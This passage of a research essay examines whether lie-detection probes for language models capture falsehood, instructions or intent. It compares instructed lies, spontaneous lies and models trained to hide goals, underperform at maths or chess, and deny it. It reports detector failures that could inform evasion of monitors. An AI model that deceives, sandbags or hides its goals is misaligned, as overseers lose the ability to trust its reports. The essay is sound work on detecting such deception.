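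An experimenter could look for similar evidence in case B by changing what the passenger knows. If the system prompt said that she was an off-duty pilot who had refused to crew the flight, a chatbot that was only following the rule about what to say would presumably still tell her that the weather was the reason.

While playing a company spokesman, a model might internally represent the company's story as true. The table excludes this possibility by assumption, but Hopkins and colleagues mention it as a reason to doubt some of their own labels. If it happens, the model is closer to the servant who believes that Madam is out than to the indifferent receptionist.

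Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining a model as lying if it contradicts what the default assistant believes, even if the character it is playing would agree with the statement. They justify this by safety, since readers receive the same false information whatever produced it. That is a sensible reason to look for such statements, but it doesn't show that a model is trying to mislead anybody when it plays a flat-earther at the user's request.

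### What does a lie detector learn from ordered lies?

These distinctions matter for anyone building a lie detector. Many detectors are *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes text. Researchers often train them on ordered lies because these are easy to collect. In case D, the researcher can tell the model to lie in half of her prompts and be honest in the other half, so she knows which answers to label as lies.

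The label then matches the instruction exactly, so a probe could classify every answer correctly by detecting that the prompt had asked for a lie, without detecting anything about the answer itself. It might flag the teacher's quiz sentence as a lie and miss the airline's story about the weather.

Von Klinski and colleagues found evidence of this problem. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which responded sometimes as the ordinary assistant and sometimes as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They measured probes by *AUROC*, which here is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

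Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B when each answer appeared with the prompt that had produced it. Von Klinski and colleagues then put the true and false answers after the same prompt, so that the prompt no longer showed which answers were true. One probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44. The probe from *Did you lie?*, which reads the model's reply to a follow-up question about whether it lied, fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Some other earlier probes hardly changed.

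They also found the opposite problem. A model's honest answers usually follow its instructions too, so a probe may learn to treat obedience as a sign of honesty. To test this, they asked questions like "What is 7+6?" and told the model to put its answer in square brackets. The true answer was "(13)", which broke the rule, and the false one was "[11]", which followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception performed badly elsewhere because it tended to rank answers the wrong way round. This is worrying for case B, where the chatbot obeys the airline by saying something false.

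Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses a simple game to show how this can happen. A model knows whether a secret number is 0 or 1, and has to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true answer is always the answer the game requires. If a probe is trained only on conversations with allies, we therefore can't tell from those conversations whether it has learned to detect the true answer or the required one. With a rival, the two answers always differ, so a probe that detects the required answer will get the truth backwards.

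For one model that always lied to rivals, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same examples, which shows that a probe can fail badly even when the true number is recoverable from the model's activity. However, Jayabahu's game is very simple and states the number in the prompt, and the better probe had about twice as many training examples.

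Ordered lies can still be good training material if researchers vary whether the answer obeys the order. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on prompts telling the model to answer incorrectly. They gave each of these prompts both a false answer, which obeyed it, and a true answer, which disobeyed it, and labelled each answer by whether it was true. The probe scored 0.98 when true and false answers followed the same prompt, and 1.000 in the square-bracket test. As they acknowledge, the second result isn't surprising, because they designed the training data to remove that confusion.

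Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that the model was contradicting what it normally believes. It should flag the quiz, the airline, the boiler and the test alike, so we could not use it to tell which of them involves an attempt to mislead.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) takes a more optimistic view of probes trained on pairs of instructions. It found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, while the choice of training data explained 2.5%. It suggests that these probes capture the *intent* to deceive. But replacing an instruction to be honest with an instruction to lie changes what the model has been asked to do, and it may also make the model try to deceive its reader. The effect of the system prompt doesn't show which of these changes the probe has learned to detect.

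### Do detectors work on lies that nobody ordered?

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous lies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The system prompt told the model to deceive in the instructed case, and gave it a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so in the spontaneous case. Luikham measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a probe detects and the share of honest answers it labels honest.

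Most of a probe's ability to detect lies transferred between spontaneous and instructed lies. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed ones. The best result for a probe trained on instructed lies and tested on spontaneous ones was 0.89, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous lies.

The probe transferred much less well when it also had to classify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. These results come from one model, which rarely fabricated answers spontaneously, so the figure for fabrications is particularly uncertain. Another language model also judged which spontaneous answers were deceptive, whereas the labels for instructed answers came from the prompt.

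*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much larger gap. A detector separated instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly, but at the threshold the researchers used, it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from a model with 8 billion parameters and 2% of those from a model with 70 billion. The researchers note that the lies it missed were subtle. Perhaps it would also have missed instructed lies that were equally subtle, in which case the lack of an instruction doesn't fully explain the gap.

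Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of doing badly at maths, and to deny it when asked. Three detectors that didn't read the models' written reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on Varied Deception, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies, where 0.50 is chance. A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But it had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had mainly used the same kind of reasoning to check that the models held their hidden beliefs.

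A further test by Cooney and colleagues complicates the conclusion that the detectors had learned to detect instructions. They took the models with beliefs about gender and produced the same denials by prompting instead of training. Two of the three detectors did poorly on the prompted denials as well as the trained ones. Only the detector that used a follow-up question did well on the prompted denials, scoring 0.85. It did worse on the trained ones, and that drop does look like an effect of training.

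Hopkins and colleagues also found that how well a detector works depends on the kind of lie. They trained detectors on lies from 12 settings, adapting whole language models instead of using probes. AUROC reached 0.95 on kinds of lies the detectors had seen in training, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors transferred best between similar settings. For example, training on a model's false claims that it couldn't produce ASCII art helped a detector spot deliberately bad chess.

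The most encouraging results come from FIBS, a much larger collection of falsehoods. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, mostly artificial ones in which the text shows whether the model's answer is false. They then tested the probes on models with hidden goals. Two models gave the same denial of having a certain goal, which was true of one and false of the other. A reader couldn't have told from the conversations which model was lying, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

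Cooney and colleagues' probes had done badly in this setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues had more varied training data, and their best probes could also read more of a model's internal activity at once. Their results suggest that poor transfer is a limitation of particular probes, not of probes in general. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues were looking for statements that the model believes are false, so their success isn't evidence that the probes can recognise an attempt to mislead, and they don't claim that it is.

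### One label or several?

A non-deceptionist may think this is right. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* that models lie when they generate statements they believe to be false. There is a good case for giving all such statements one label.

The best argument for a single label is that researchers can check whether it applies. Hollinsworth and colleagues call the statements they want to detect *knowing falsehoods*, to avoid disputes about deception and intent. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model disbelieves what it says: the conversation clearly shows that the statement is false, the model says otherwise once the pressure is removed, or its training required it to learn the truth. No test as simple as these shows whether a chatbot intends a passenger to believe what it says.

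Requiring a judgement about intent would probably also make the labels less reliable. Hopkins and colleagues told the language model that judged their examples "do NOT infer intent", and about 25% of their labels still changed when it reviewed them. But their instructions also define an omission as "deliberately" leaving out important information and a half-truth as mixing true and false information "to mislead". A judge can hardly apply these definitions without considering what the model being judged was trying to do.

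The single label also fits the non-deceptionist's view of people, which counts the cheating student as a liar without requiring a victim. It would be odd to require one for a chatbot. An airline passenger who misses a payment she was owed because of what a chatbot told her is no better off if the chatbot was indifferent to what she believed.

But "states something it believes is false" is broader than the definitions that non-deceptionists defend, which also require an assertion. A label based only on disbelief would make the quiz sentence a lie. Ren and colleagues avoid this by choosing their examples carefully, and Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid it by counting only "asserted" statements. So even the single label depends on judging whether a statement is an assertion, and the disagreement about the peanut butter draft shows that this isn't always easy.

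The alternative is to record several facts about each falsehood and let readers apply whichever definition they prefer. For the four cases, the labels might look like this:

| Case | Does the model disbelieve it? | Does the reader know the truth? | What effect on belief does the instruction call for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: quiz | Yes | Yes | None |
| B: airline | Yes | No | The passenger believes it was the weather |
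| C: boiler | Yes | Yes, at first | The tenant is no longer sure |
| D: test | Yes | Yes | None |

There is a partial precedent in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which separates deceptive *intention* from deceptive *behaviour* and requires both for deception.

With these labels, a deceptionist could pick out the airline and the boiler, and someone looking only for disbelieved statements could use all four. The labels don't distinguish the quiz from the test, or either of them from a machine version of the cheating student, whose dean also knows the truth. A non-deceptionist would need another label for whether the model put the sentence forward as true.

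The column on intended effect describes the instruction because that is what researchers can usually find out. They should record the model's own aim separately, often as "unknown". Treating the airline's aim as the chatbot's would settle the hard question in case B just by labelling. It would also fail when a model lies spontaneously, because researchers would have no instruction to consult in the cases where they would most like to know the model's aim.

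Separate labels would take more work, but they would let researchers test what a detector has learned. Suppose a researcher collects pairs of conversations in which the airline gives the same order and the chatbot writes the same false sentence about the weather. In one conversation the passenger knows nothing about the missing crew, and in the other she has already told the chatbot that she knows about it. Under the single label, a detector that flags both conversations is correct. Separate labels would show that it responds to the falsehood, or to the order, whether or not there is anyone to deceive. If the detector flagged only the first conversation, the researcher would still have to check that it wasn't just reacting to the passenger's remark about the crew.
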